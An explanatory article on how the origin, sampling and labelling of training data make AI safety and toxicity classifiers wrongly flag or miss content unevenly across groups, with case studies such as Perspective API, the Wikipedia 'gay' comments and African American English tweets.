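# How the sources of training data make AI safety classifiers err more on some groups than others

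## What is a safety classifier, and what does the provenance of its data include?

A safety classifier is a model that scores or labels content as harmful or harmless. Social media companies use classifiers to find abusive posts, and AI developers use them to screen what people type into a chatbot and what the chatbot sends back. Classifiers sometimes flag harmless content or miss harmful content, and researchers have repeatedly found that these errors affect some groups more than others. For example, classifiers wrongly flag harmless posts in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken mainly by Black Americans, more often than comparable posts in other varieties. The provenance of the training data seems to explain much of this disparity. Provenance includes where the examples came from, how they were chosen, who or what labelled them, and what instructions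 the labellers were given.

### From labelled examples to an action

To build a classifier, a team gathers posts, prompts or images, and annotators (people paid or recruited to label training examples) mark each one as harmful or harmless. Training software then adjusts the model's internal parameters until its output matches those labels as often as possible. The model is given no separate definition of harm, so it learns whatever features of the examples help predict the labels, adding to any general knowledge of language from earlier training on unlabelled text.

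*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) describes this process as a chain of functions. A sampler uses a set of keywords, which may be empty, to produce a collection of texts. An annotation step uses the texts and the guidelines to produce labels. Another step converts each text into a list of numbers, from which the model learns to predict the label. Because the guidelines are a separate input, two teams that label the same posts under different guidelines can end up with different classifiers.

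After training, the classifier gives each new item a score, typically between 0 and 1. Whoever runs it chooses the threshold above which an item counts as harmful and decides what to do with those items, such as removing a post, sending it to a human reviewer, or refusing a prompt. If the action is removal, a comment that scores 0.74 is removed under a threshold of 0.7 but stays up under 0.8.

### Where classifiers sit

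The most familiar use of safety classifiers is platform moderation. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that AI tools handled half of Meta's content review in June 2026, and that Meta wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. In March, Meta (2026) announced that its newer systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was limited to around 80 languages. It also said that people would keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts.

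Classifiers also check what goes into and comes out of generative AI systems, which produce text or images on request. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an image generator with two filters. The input filter blocks prompts that contain racial slurs, and the output filter checks the finished picture for sexually explicit material before the user sees it. Many newer filters for chatbots are guard models, which are safety classifiers that developers build from a large language model to judge the prompts and replies of other AI systems.

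Other classifiers filter the text used to train a language model, before anyone uses the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes how developers ran automated filters over the training corpus to remove sexual content and sensitive personal information. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice because the writer of a web page dropped from the corpus will probably never find out, whereas someone whose post is removed can often appeal.

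Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, appears throughout the research on uneven errors. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 to help websites keep comment sections civil. It scores toxicity. Under Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough that other people will probably quit the conversation. By 2023, companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to test their models' output and reduce harmful training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and it eventually covered 18 languages. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. The service closes on 31 December 2026, partly because of falling demand for a standalone tool, according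 to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### The four parts of provenance

The provenance of a classifier's data includes where the content came from, how it was sampled, who labelled it and under what instructions, and which data or labels, if any, a machine made. Different people often make these decisions, and each can go wrong separately. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes all four for the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) covers the wider field, reviewing 63 public training datasets for abuse detection.

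The source is the place where people originally wrote or posted the content. Twitter supplied all or part of 39 of the 63 datasets, mostly because it was easy to collect from. Tweets are short, and Twitter's users tend to be younger and wealthier than the general population, so a classifier trained on tweets may do badly on longer texts by other people. OpenAI's team found that models trained on public datasets performed poorly on the company's own traffic, in which items were usually much longer and often contained worked examples for the language model to copy. The team therefore drew new examples from that traffic, so the company's customers helped to determine what the next version learned from. Jigsaw did something similar with Perspective. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports 38 million training records from live requests to the service,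 heavily skewed towards English.

Sampling is the choice of which items to take from a source. Random sampling is rarely practical because harmful content is rare. Only 0.017% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled contained hateful content involving threats, or about two in every 10,000. Teams commonly search for slurs, hashtags or known offenders instead. In the datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, an average of 36.7% of the content was abusive, compared with probably less than 1% in ordinary online communities. Such searches can badly skew the data. In one much-cited collection of tweets, a single account wrote 99% of the items labelled racist, and a model can do well on data like that by learning one person's style. OpenAI mixed three streams: random items, items that the current classifier scored as probably harmful, and items that it scored close to 0.5, where it was least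 certain. This mixture finds rare cases efficiently, but the current classifier then helps select the training examples for its successor.

Provenance also includes who labelled the data and what instructions they followed. Annotators in Venezuela, where most people do not speak English, labelled one widely used set of English tweets. Their knowledge of American slang and dialect is unknown, and most datasets come with even less information about their annotators: 27 of the 63 have no details, and another 24 have very few. Instructions also vary widely. Some teams define hate speech and separate it from merely offensive language, while others ask annotators for their own opinion. Even small differences in wording can change a label. Jigsaw's public definition says a toxic comment is both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotation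 scheme accepted either condition alone. A rude joke that wouldn't make anyone leave would therefore count as toxic under the scheme, even though it doesn't meet the public definition.

A model can generate the training examples, the labels or both. OpenAI had too few real posts about self-harm to begin training, so the team prompted its language model GPT-3 to write some, varying the narrator, the time of the event and the standard of spelling. It also filled sentence templates with the names of groups and of ordinary objects, after an earlier version of the classifier had confidently scored the phrase "black women." as hateful. But performance fell when the team added twice as many machine-written examples as it had existing labelled ones, without checking the new labels. Jigsaw used a model to label real text, publishing machine-made labels for roughly 95 million comments from Wikipedia's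 discussion pages, far more than its annotators could have read. A classifier trained on such labels also learns the errors of the model that produced them.

In practice, it is hard for outsiders to separate the effects of the four parts. Perspective flags AAE disproportionately, but Jigsaw did not document its annotators or labelling procedures. Hartmann and colleagues therefore conclude that outsiders cannot establish whether the cause is who did the labelling, what Jigsaw told them to do, or which texts they saw.

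### Counting the errors

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that a classifier wrongly flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful items that it misses. Keeping the two rates separate is important because accuracy alone is a poor measure when harm is rare. On a platform where 1% of posts are abusive, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate, with an FPR of zero and an FNR of 100%. An error gap is the difference in either rate between two groups, or between one group and the average.

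Consider a hypothetical platform with 9,000 harmless posts from group A and 1,000 from group B. The classifier has an FPR of 5% for A and 10% for B, so it wrongly flags 450 posts from A and 100 from B. The overall FPR is 5.5%, which is close to A's rate because A wrote 90% of the harmless posts. Someone who saw only the overall rate would have no reason to suspect that B's harmless posts are twice as likely to be flagged as A's. The disparity is even harder to see when the group is smaller. If B had written only 100 of the 10,000 posts, the overall FPR would have been 5.05%.

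Companies do publish averages of this kind. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Meta said its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers "on average". Employees, however, told the Guardian that the company's AI often removes posts it should leave up and handles nuance poorly, particularly outside English. Both statements could be true, which is why Hao and colleagues recommend breaking headline figures down by subgroup. Auditors have developed more formal measures for doing so.

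A natural response to the gap is to raise the threshold, so that the classifier flags less. Suppose that the invented platform also has 200 harmful posts in group B, and that it moves the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8:

| Threshold | A: harmless posts flagged (of 9,000) | B: harmless posts flagged (of 1,000) | Overall FPR | B: harmful posts missed (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 450 (5%) | 100 (10%) | 5.5% | 40 (20%) |
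| 0.8 | 180 (2%) | 50 (5%) | 2.3% | 70 (35%) |

Group B has 50 fewer wrongful flags and 30 more missed cases of abuse. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but a higher threshold never adds wrongful flags or reduces missed abuse, because it can only remove items from the flagged pile. Whether the gap between the groups has narrowed depends on the measure. The difference in FPR fell from five percentage points to three, but the risk of a wrongful flag for B's harmless posts rose from twice that of A's to two and a half times. The platform could raise the threshold for B alone and bring its FPR down to A's original 5%, but it would still miss the same 70 abusive posts from B, and it would need to know which posts belong to B. To reduce both kinds of error for B, the classifier has to get better at separating B's harmful posts from its harmless ones, which depends largely on the examples and labels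 it learned from.

Thresholds used in practice often have a weak basis. Researchers who used Perspective commonly treated every score above a fixed value, such as 0.7, as toxic, often without reporting the value. Hartmann and colleagues note that the score measures neither how severe a comment is nor how many annotators would object to it. Jigsaw scaled the score against a test set in which half the comments were toxic, a proportion found in almost no real forum.

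### Author groups and mentioned groups

A post can belong to group B because members of B wrote it, which makes B its author group, or because it is about them, which makes B its mentioned group. A classifier can fail either group. If B is the mentioned group, the 200 harmful posts in the example are attacks on B, and every miss leaves its members exposed. If B is the author group, the same 200 posts are abuse that members of B wrote, and the misses hurt the people the posts are about. Wrongful flags silence B's members when B is the author group. When B is the mentioned group, they suppress discussion of B by anybody, including historians and journalists.

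Studies of bias against the groups a text mentions often appear alongside studies of bias against the groups who write it, and readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) discusses wrongful flags on mentions of women, LGBTQ+ people and minorities separately from bias against African American English (AAE). A post in AAE about the weather mentions no group, and a news report in standard English about Black women doesn't show which group its author belongs to. Sometimes the author and the subject are the same, as when a lesbian uses a reclaimed slur (one that members of the targeted group use without hostility) about herself.

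The evidence for the two also comes from different methods. Mentions are fairly easy to find, because software can search for identity terms, the words that name a group. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) did this in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, using sentences from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They compared only sentences that at least one filter had caught. Among these, a list of sexual words that AI developers have used to filter training data flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender (non-transgender) people. These are flag rates rather than FPRs, because the comparison left out sentences that no filter caught and annotators judged only 500 sentences in the study.

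Authorship is much harder to establish. Only four of the 63 datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed fully describe who wrote the content, and in all four the writers produced it specially for the dataset. Researchers who study author groups therefore often rely on a stand-in such as dialect, which identifies only some members of a group. A high flag rate for sentences about transgender people does not show how a classifier handles posts by transgender people, many of which have nothing to do with gender.

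## Why do classifiers learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of harm?

If a group's name appears mostly in attacks on that group, the name alone predicts the harmful label well, and a classifier can rely on it without learning what an attack looks like. This can happen even when every label is correct, because the problem is which texts the team collected. The best-known case is a toxicity classifier that Jigsaw researchers trained on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles.

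### The word "gay" in the Wikipedia comments

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied 127,820 comments that human raters had marked as toxic or non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. A classifier has to reason in the other direction, from the word to the label, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

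P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay")

The left-hand side is the probability that a comment is toxic, given that it contains the word. In a test set from the same collection, 9.6% of comments were toxic. The result is 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.576, or about 58%. Put as counts, roughly 640 of the training comments contained "gay" and 370 of those were toxic. (The published 3% is a rounded figure, so the true share could lie anywhere between about 48% and 68%.) The same sum for other terms gives very different answers:

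| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The last row is based on two or three toxic comments, so it means little by itself. But the contrast between "homosexual" and "heterosexual" is what one would expect if people use "homosexual" as an insult and rarely use "heterosexual" as one.

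Google's own account of the case, *Pinpointing the Bias*, goes further, reporting that the raters' labels were correct and that most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. In the published frequencies, "gay" is the only term for which more than half of the comments were toxic, with "queer" just under half, although the public version of Perspective was also trained on other comments. A classifier can learn the association even when most comments mentioning a group are non-toxic. In a later collection from the commenting platform Civil Comments, about 81% of comments mentioning gay or lesbian people were non-toxic, against 92% of all comments, according to *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias in Toxic Comment Detection* (2019). Gay and lesbian people were still among the groups with the highest false positive rates.

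The 58% also depends on how the team assembled the Wikipedia data. Razo and Kübler (2020) point out in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* that the team added comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, to raise the share of abuse. Suppose that only 1% of comments on some forum are toxic, and that "gay" appears in the same share of toxic comments, and the same share of harmless ones, as in the Wikipedia data. By Bayes' rule, a forum comment containing "gay" then has about an 11% chance of being toxic. People use the word in the same way in both places, but comments containing it are far more often toxic in the model's training data than on the forum.

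None of this would matter much if the model learned to use the rest of the sentence. Dixon and colleagues used convolutional neural networks, which process short runs of neighbouring words and can in principle tell an insult from a harmless mention. But training corrects a model only where it makes mistakes, and only about 270 harmless comments in the training data contained "gay". Calling them all toxic would lower the model's accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, so training put very little pressure on it to learn the distinction. The problem is worst in short sentences such as "I am a gay man", where the other words give almost no evidence either way. Toxic comments also tend to be short, so brevity itself raises the toxicity score.

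### What harmless sentences scored

Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported that Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, had typed descriptions of people into Perspective within a few months of its release. She found that identifying as black or gay raised the score, as did mentioning deafness or a wheelchair. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) lists scores from August 2017. "I am a gay black woman" scored 0.87, "I am a gay man" 0.57, "I am a woman" 0.42 and "I am a man" 0.20. A site that removed everything above 0.7 would have removed the first of these.

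A person familiar with Jigsaw told Roberts (2017, *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*) that comments containing such phrases were likely to contain swear words or other offensive language, which is much the same explanation as the researchers gave. But the word counts do not explain every score. "I am a white man" scored 0.66, higher than "I am a gay man", although "white" was only slightly more common in toxic Wikipedia comments (0.9%) than in all of them (0.7%). The New York Times had also given Jigsaw its comment archive to help develop the tool, which may account for some of the difference.

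The pattern also appeared in sentences where people were not describing themselves. Lucy Vasserman, one of the researchers on the Wikipedia study, later gave examples from a "naively trained" model in a talk, *Conversation—AI*. The sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, and a one-line definition of a Muslim scored 0.46. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) give an example in which only the name of the group changes. Toxicity classifiers predicted that "Some people are gay" was toxic and that "Some people are straight" was not.

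### Adding harmless examples

To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and filled them with 51 identity terms. Some templates were harmless ("I am" followed by the term) and others toxic ("I hate all" followed by the term). This gave 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Because every term appears in the same sentences, any difference in error rates between terms must come from the terms themselves. The researchers summed up the differences as

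false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|,

where FPR is measured on the whole test set, FPRₜ on the sentences containing term t, and the sum runs over all the terms. A model that treated every term alike would score zero. (Auditors have since developed measures that do not depend on a threshold.)

To correct the imbalance, the team added harmless passages from Wikipedia articles for each of the most skewed terms, until the toxic share of examples containing the term matched that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths. If they had added only long passages, the model could have learned that "gay" is harmless in long texts but still treated it as toxic in short ones. They added 4,620 passages, less than 4% of the original data. Most were probably for "gay", since the published frequencies imply that lowering its toxic share from 58% to 9.6%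 would take about 3,200 harmless examples. The team assumed that published articles are not toxic, so nobody had to label the passages. Raters checked 1,000 of them and judged 99.5% to be non-toxic.

The team trained three models ten times each: one on the original data, one on the repaired data, and a control with 4,620 article passages chosen at random.

| Measure | Original data | Random passages added | Matched passages added |
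|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness in wrongful flags (the sum above) | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Unevenness in missed abuse (the same sum with FNR) | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The repair barely changed AUC, while the unevenness in wrongful flags fell by 29%. The control got slightly worse, so the improvement came from the choice of passages rather than the extra text. The size of the remaining gap is harder to interpret. The totals presumably combine all ten training runs, since a sum over 51 terms cannot exceed 51 if rates run from 0 to 1. If so, the average term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the repair and about 10 points after it.

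Vasserman compared an early version of Perspective's toxicity model with a later one. The later version did much better on template sentences, but its results on real comments were mixed. It improved on short comments but was still weak on them.

One likely reason is that encyclopedia articles poorly represent how people talk about themselves. An article might describe the history of gay rights or a director's films in neutral, third-person prose, but it will hardly ever contain "I'm gay and my mum still doesn't know" or a joke between friends. The added passages therefore teach the model that "gay" is harmless alongside encyclopedic words, but its worst errors were on other kinds of text.

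There is some evidence for this from BERT, a newer type of language model. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) trained BERT on the Wikipedia toxicity data and looked at the 487 test comments that contained "gay". They found clusters of harmless comments in which words such as "homosexual", "sexuality" and "LGBT" also weighed heavily in the model's decision. The model already got most neutral discussion of sexual orientation right, but it gave a toxicity probability of 0.85 to a sentence complaining that something was disrespectful to gay people. Ebert and colleagues concluded that any new examples should differ from the contexts a model already recognises as harmless. They also inserted 13 of Dixon's identity terms into 10,000 harmless comments, which raised the probability of a toxic label by only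 6 percentage points on average, compared with 41 points for a list made up mostly of swear words. That is reassuring about the list as a whole, but an average over terms as different as "atheist" and "gay" can hide a larger effect for one of them.

Google tried to fill the gap with Project Respect, which it describes in *Fairness matters*. It invited LGBTIQ+ people and their supporters, some of them at Pride events, to contribute positive statements about themselves or people they love to an open dataset.

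This kind of fix also works only for the words that someone thinks to check. After Jigsaw had published its method, *Unintended Machine Learning Biases as Social Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (October 2019) reported that Perspective gave toxicity scores of 0.03 to "I am a tall person", 0.44 to "I am a deaf person" and 0.62 to "I am a person with mental illness". Slang is even harder to list in advance. In tests for *SLAyiNG* (2025), a filter trained on Jigsaw's toxic comments flagged 7.81% of harmless examples of queer slang.

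### Collecting by keyword

The Wikipedia team started from a broad sample and enriched it. Keyword searches can skew the data much further.

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, collected tweets over two months with 17 search terms, including "islam terrorism", "feminazi" and "MKR", short for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. They labelled 3,383 tweets as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither. As intended, the searches also brought in harmless uses of the same words, such as tweets arguing against a ban on Muslims. Even so, Waseem and Hovy noticed what they called a sampling effect. Viewers of the cooking show had written many of the sexist tweets, and many of the racist ones concerned Islam or Judaism. When they trained a classifier on strings of up to four letters, the strings that most strongly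 indicated racism included "isla", "slam" and "musl". The classifier had learned to treat the name of the religion and its followers as a sign of racism, much as the Wikipedia model had learned to treat "gay" as a sign of harm.

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) showed that the same thing happens with words that name no group. It ranked the words in two Twitter datasets by how strongly each was associated with abuse. In one, which was close to a random sample, the top ten were all slurs, swear words and insults. In the other, Waseem and Hovy's, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". Many of its tweets were about whether women should commentate on football, and these often contained sexist remarks. The dataset had hardly any harmless tweets about football to balance them.

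Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on that data and ran it on 500 new tweets chosen at random from those mentioning football or sport. It flagged 70% as abusive, while a manual check found that at most 5% were. Even if the classifier caught every abusive tweet in the sample, its false positive rate was at least 68%. A classifier like this detects a topic, but it can look good at detecting subtle sexism that uses no insulting words, because in its own dataset a mention of football is usually enough to get the right answer.

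Researchers normally test a classifier on held-out examples from the same dataset, which share its quirks, so a standard evaluation won't reveal the problem. Tested this way, the classifier scored 80.5 on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Removing 25 topic words, chosen because they had no evident connection with abuse, cut the score to 74.7. When Wiegand and colleagues tested the classifier on five other abuse datasets, it scored between 53 and 62.

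Words associated with particular groups were also correlated with abuse in the other topic-based collections. In one, almost 80% of the 256 uses of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts, and "Hollywood" was among the words most predictive of abuse because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In a set of Facebook posts, common Arabic personal names such as Nahid were strongly correlated with abuse, so a classifier trained on those posts might penalise a comment for greeting somebody by name.

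### Learning one person's style

Nine users wrote the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's data, and one of them wrote 99% of those tweets. The sexist tweets came from 613 users, but Wiegand and colleagues found that two accounts had written more than 70% of them. Topic and author are hard to separate here, because an account that posts almost 2,000 times about Islam also has a recognisable way of writing about it. A model that learns either the topic or the style can label nearly all the racist tweets correctly. It doesn't need user names, because vocabulary, punctuation and recurring phrases can identify the writer.

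Wiegand and colleagues cite two systems whose developers deliberately added author information to the text and reported good results, but had evaluated them only on this dataset. On a real platform, thousands of people write racist posts, and most of them will sound nothing like one prolific account. A classifier that has learned to recognise that account will probably miss abuse, particularly of groups the account never wrote about, and wrongly flag harmless posts on the account's favourite subject.

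It is less certain how much of the problem comes from keyword sampling and how much from the source of the text. Wiegand and colleagues compared datasets from Wikipedia, Twitter and Facebook, so the sampling method and the source varied together. Razo and Kübler held the source constant by drawing both broad and topic-based samples from each of two collections, the Wikipedia comments and the larger Civil Comments set. In the Wikipedia data, F1 for abusive posts was 65.6 with broad sampling and 52.0 with topic sampling. In the Civil Comments data, it was 33.7 and 28.9. They concluded that the source can matter more than the sampling strategy, and the gap between the two broad-sampling scores supports this. But topic sampling also lowered F1 by almost 14 points on the Wikipedia comments, which is not a small loss. They also measured overall performance and did not look for errors like the football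 tweets, so their results don't show how much each cause contributes to wrongful flags for particular groups.

Wiegand and colleagues recommend limiting the number of posts from any one author and, like Dixon and colleagues, adding examples that contain the skewed words. Adding examples is easy for the word "football", because a random tweet about football is unlikely to be sexist. They warn that adding examples would not fully fix Waseem and Hovy's data, which contains more skewed words than the few they name.

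## How do the people who label the data affect whose speech is flagged?

The raters seem to have labelled the Wikipedia comments correctly, and the problem was which comments the team had collected. With dialect, the labels themselves may be wrong. In AAE, "his ass" can simply mean "him". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) compared Perspective's toxicity scores for two sentences that AAE speakers understand as harmless. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%. An annotator who doesn't know the dialect may read the second sentence as rude, and a classifier trained on that annotator's labels will learn to flag it.

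### Inferring dialect from text

Twitter accounts don't usually state the author's race, so researchers estimate dialect from the words in a tweet. Most of the AAE studies below use a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016. They matched about 60 million American tweets with census figures for the neighbourhood each one came from. From these, the model learned which words are typical of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods, and it estimates how much of a new tweet's language is associated with each population. The estimates do reflect AAE, since tweets with a high Black-associated share contain spellings and grammar that linguists had already documented in the dialect.

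The estimate of whether a tweet is in African American English (AAE) is a poor guide to its author's race. Many African Americans don't use AAE, or use it only in some settings, and some people who use it are not Black. Sap and colleagues tested the model on tweets whose authors had stated their race in a survey, and found a correlation of only 0.21 between the AAE estimate and being African American. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) adds that "racial bias" has different meanings across studies of AAE. A gap between two dialects is not the same as a gap between Black and white authors, and in the one study that measured both, the gap between authors was smaller.

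### AAE and the "offensive" label

Sap and colleagues examined two widely used sets of tweets. The first, which Thomas Davidson and others released in 2017, contains 24,783 tweets found by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech. At least three crowdworkers (people paid per task online) labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second, which Antigoni-Maria Founta and others released in 2018, contains about 100,000 tweets, and five crowdworkers labelled each as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

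In the Davidson dataset, the estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the "offensive" label at 0.42. In the Founta dataset, it correlated with the "abusive" label at 0.35. The correlations with hate speech, the more serious label, were much weaker, at −0.06 in Davidson and 0.14 in Founta. To check whether a single word was responsible, the researchers left out the tweets containing each word in turn, and almost all the correlations held. The exception was the correlation with hate speech in Founta, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets that contained the n-word spelled with a final "a", a reclaimed slur that is common in AAE.

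These correlations don't prove that annotators mislabelled AAE, because the way a team samples its texts also changes the association. Some Hatebase terms are common in AAE, so the searches behind the Davidson dataset brought in many AAE tweets that contained them. Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, counted 8,099 AAE tweets in the dataset and 3,534 in Standard American English (SAE). Annotators had labelled only 2.8% of the AAE tweets as neutral, compared with 51.8% of the SAE ones. In a third dataset, HateXplain, which draws on Twitter and the social network Gab, annotators called AAE passages neutral slightly more often than SAE passages (45.6% against 38.3%) and hateful less than half as often, but offensive more often (39.1% against 26.7%).

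A classifier learns this association whatever its cause. Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on each of their two datasets and measured false positives on held-out tweets. They then ran both classifiers on 56 million tweets with inferred dialect and on 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 survey participants who stated their race. In the table, "white-aligned" tweets are those whose words the dialect model associates with white neighbourhoods.

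| Test | Training data | AAE tweets, or Black authors | White-aligned tweets, or white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives for "offensive" | Davidson | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| False positives for "abusive" | Founta | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Average probability of "offensive", by inferred dialect | Davidson | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| Average probability of "abusive", by inferred dialect | Founta | 24.6% | 11.4% |
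| Average probability of "offensive", by stated race | Davidson | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Average probability of "abusive", by stated race | Founta | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The researchers counted false positives separately for each label, so the 46.3% includes any tweet that annotators called hate speech and the classifier called offensive, although nobody thought it harmless. Maronikolakis and colleagues counted more AAE tweets labelled hateful (4.0%) than neutral (2.8%) in the Davidson dataset, so the share of harmless AAE tweets that the classifier flagged could be quite different from 46.3%. The figures for missed harm are easier to interpret. The same classifier let through 1.1% of the AAE tweets that annotators had labelled hateful or offensive, and 7.9% of the white-aligned ones.

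The tweets in the two larger collections have no labels, so the tests on them avoid the mixing of labels. These tests instead assume, as Sap and colleagues state openly, that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. When tweets were grouped by inferred dialect, the average probability of being offensive or abusive that the classifiers gave AAE tweets was about twice what they gave tweets in the other dialect. When tweets were grouped by users' stated race, the ratio was about 1.5. The lower figure is probably the better guide to what Black users would experience, because it covers everything they posted, whereas the dialect comparison includes only tweets that the dialect model rated at least 80% likely to be in one dialect.

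### Five datasets with different annotators

If annotators' unfamiliarity with AAE causes the gap, datasets labelled by better-informed people should show less of it. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) tested five Twitter datasets that had very different annotators. Two were the datasets in Sap and colleagues' study. The third was Waseem and Hovy's, which included the tweets about a cooking show and Islam. For the fourth, Zeerak Waseem had feminist and anti-racism activists label tweets from the same searches. The fifth was a harassment dataset that Jennifer Golbeck and others labelled themselves.

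Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each dataset, using only the words and short phrases in the tweets. They then used Blodgett's model to find users who wrote mostly in AAE or mostly in SAE. This gave them 1.1 million tweets from the first group and 14.5 million from the second. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Predicted label | AAE tweets | SAE tweets | Ratio |
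|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | The researchers | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| | | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Activists | Racism | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| | | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| | | Racism and sexism | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Davidson | Crowdworkers in the US | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
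| Founta | Crowdworkers, 48% of them in Venezuela | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| | | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| | | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

The activists' labels did not remove the gap, and Davidson and colleagues concluded that activists may share the biases of academics and crowdworkers. But the activists labelled tweets from Waseem and Hovy's keyword searches, so the gap could also have come from the tweets. The ratio for spam is a further hint that annotators' sense of offence does not fully explain the gap, since unfamiliarity with AAE seems unlikely to make someone mistake a tweet for advertising.

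These are also flag rates rather than false positive rates, because nobody had labelled the 15.6 million tweets. AAE tweets might contain more of the words that the classifiers had learned to flag, and Davidson and colleagues warn that Blodgett's model may use some of those words to recognise AAE. They therefore repeated the test on tweets that all contained the same word. The n-word with a final "a" is 15 times as common in the AAE tweets. Among tweets containing it, the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset predicted hate speech less often for AAE tweets (57.8% against 64.5%) and "offensive" more often (41.8% against 34.7%). Most, but not all, of the other gaps narrowed too. Among tweets containing "bitch", the Founta classifier predicted hate speech for 7.4% of AAE tweets and 2.7% of SAE tweets.

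### The same tweets with more information

To separate the annotators' effect on labels from that of the tweets, Sap and colleagues gave three groups of crowdworkers the same 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. Each tweet received five annotations per group. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

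| Question | Text only | Told the likely dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is this offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All of these reductions were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on the second question. Annotators who knew the author's likely race answered "yes" almost a third less often to each question, so at least some of the "offensive" labels on AAE tweets depend on what annotators know rather than on the tweets' content.

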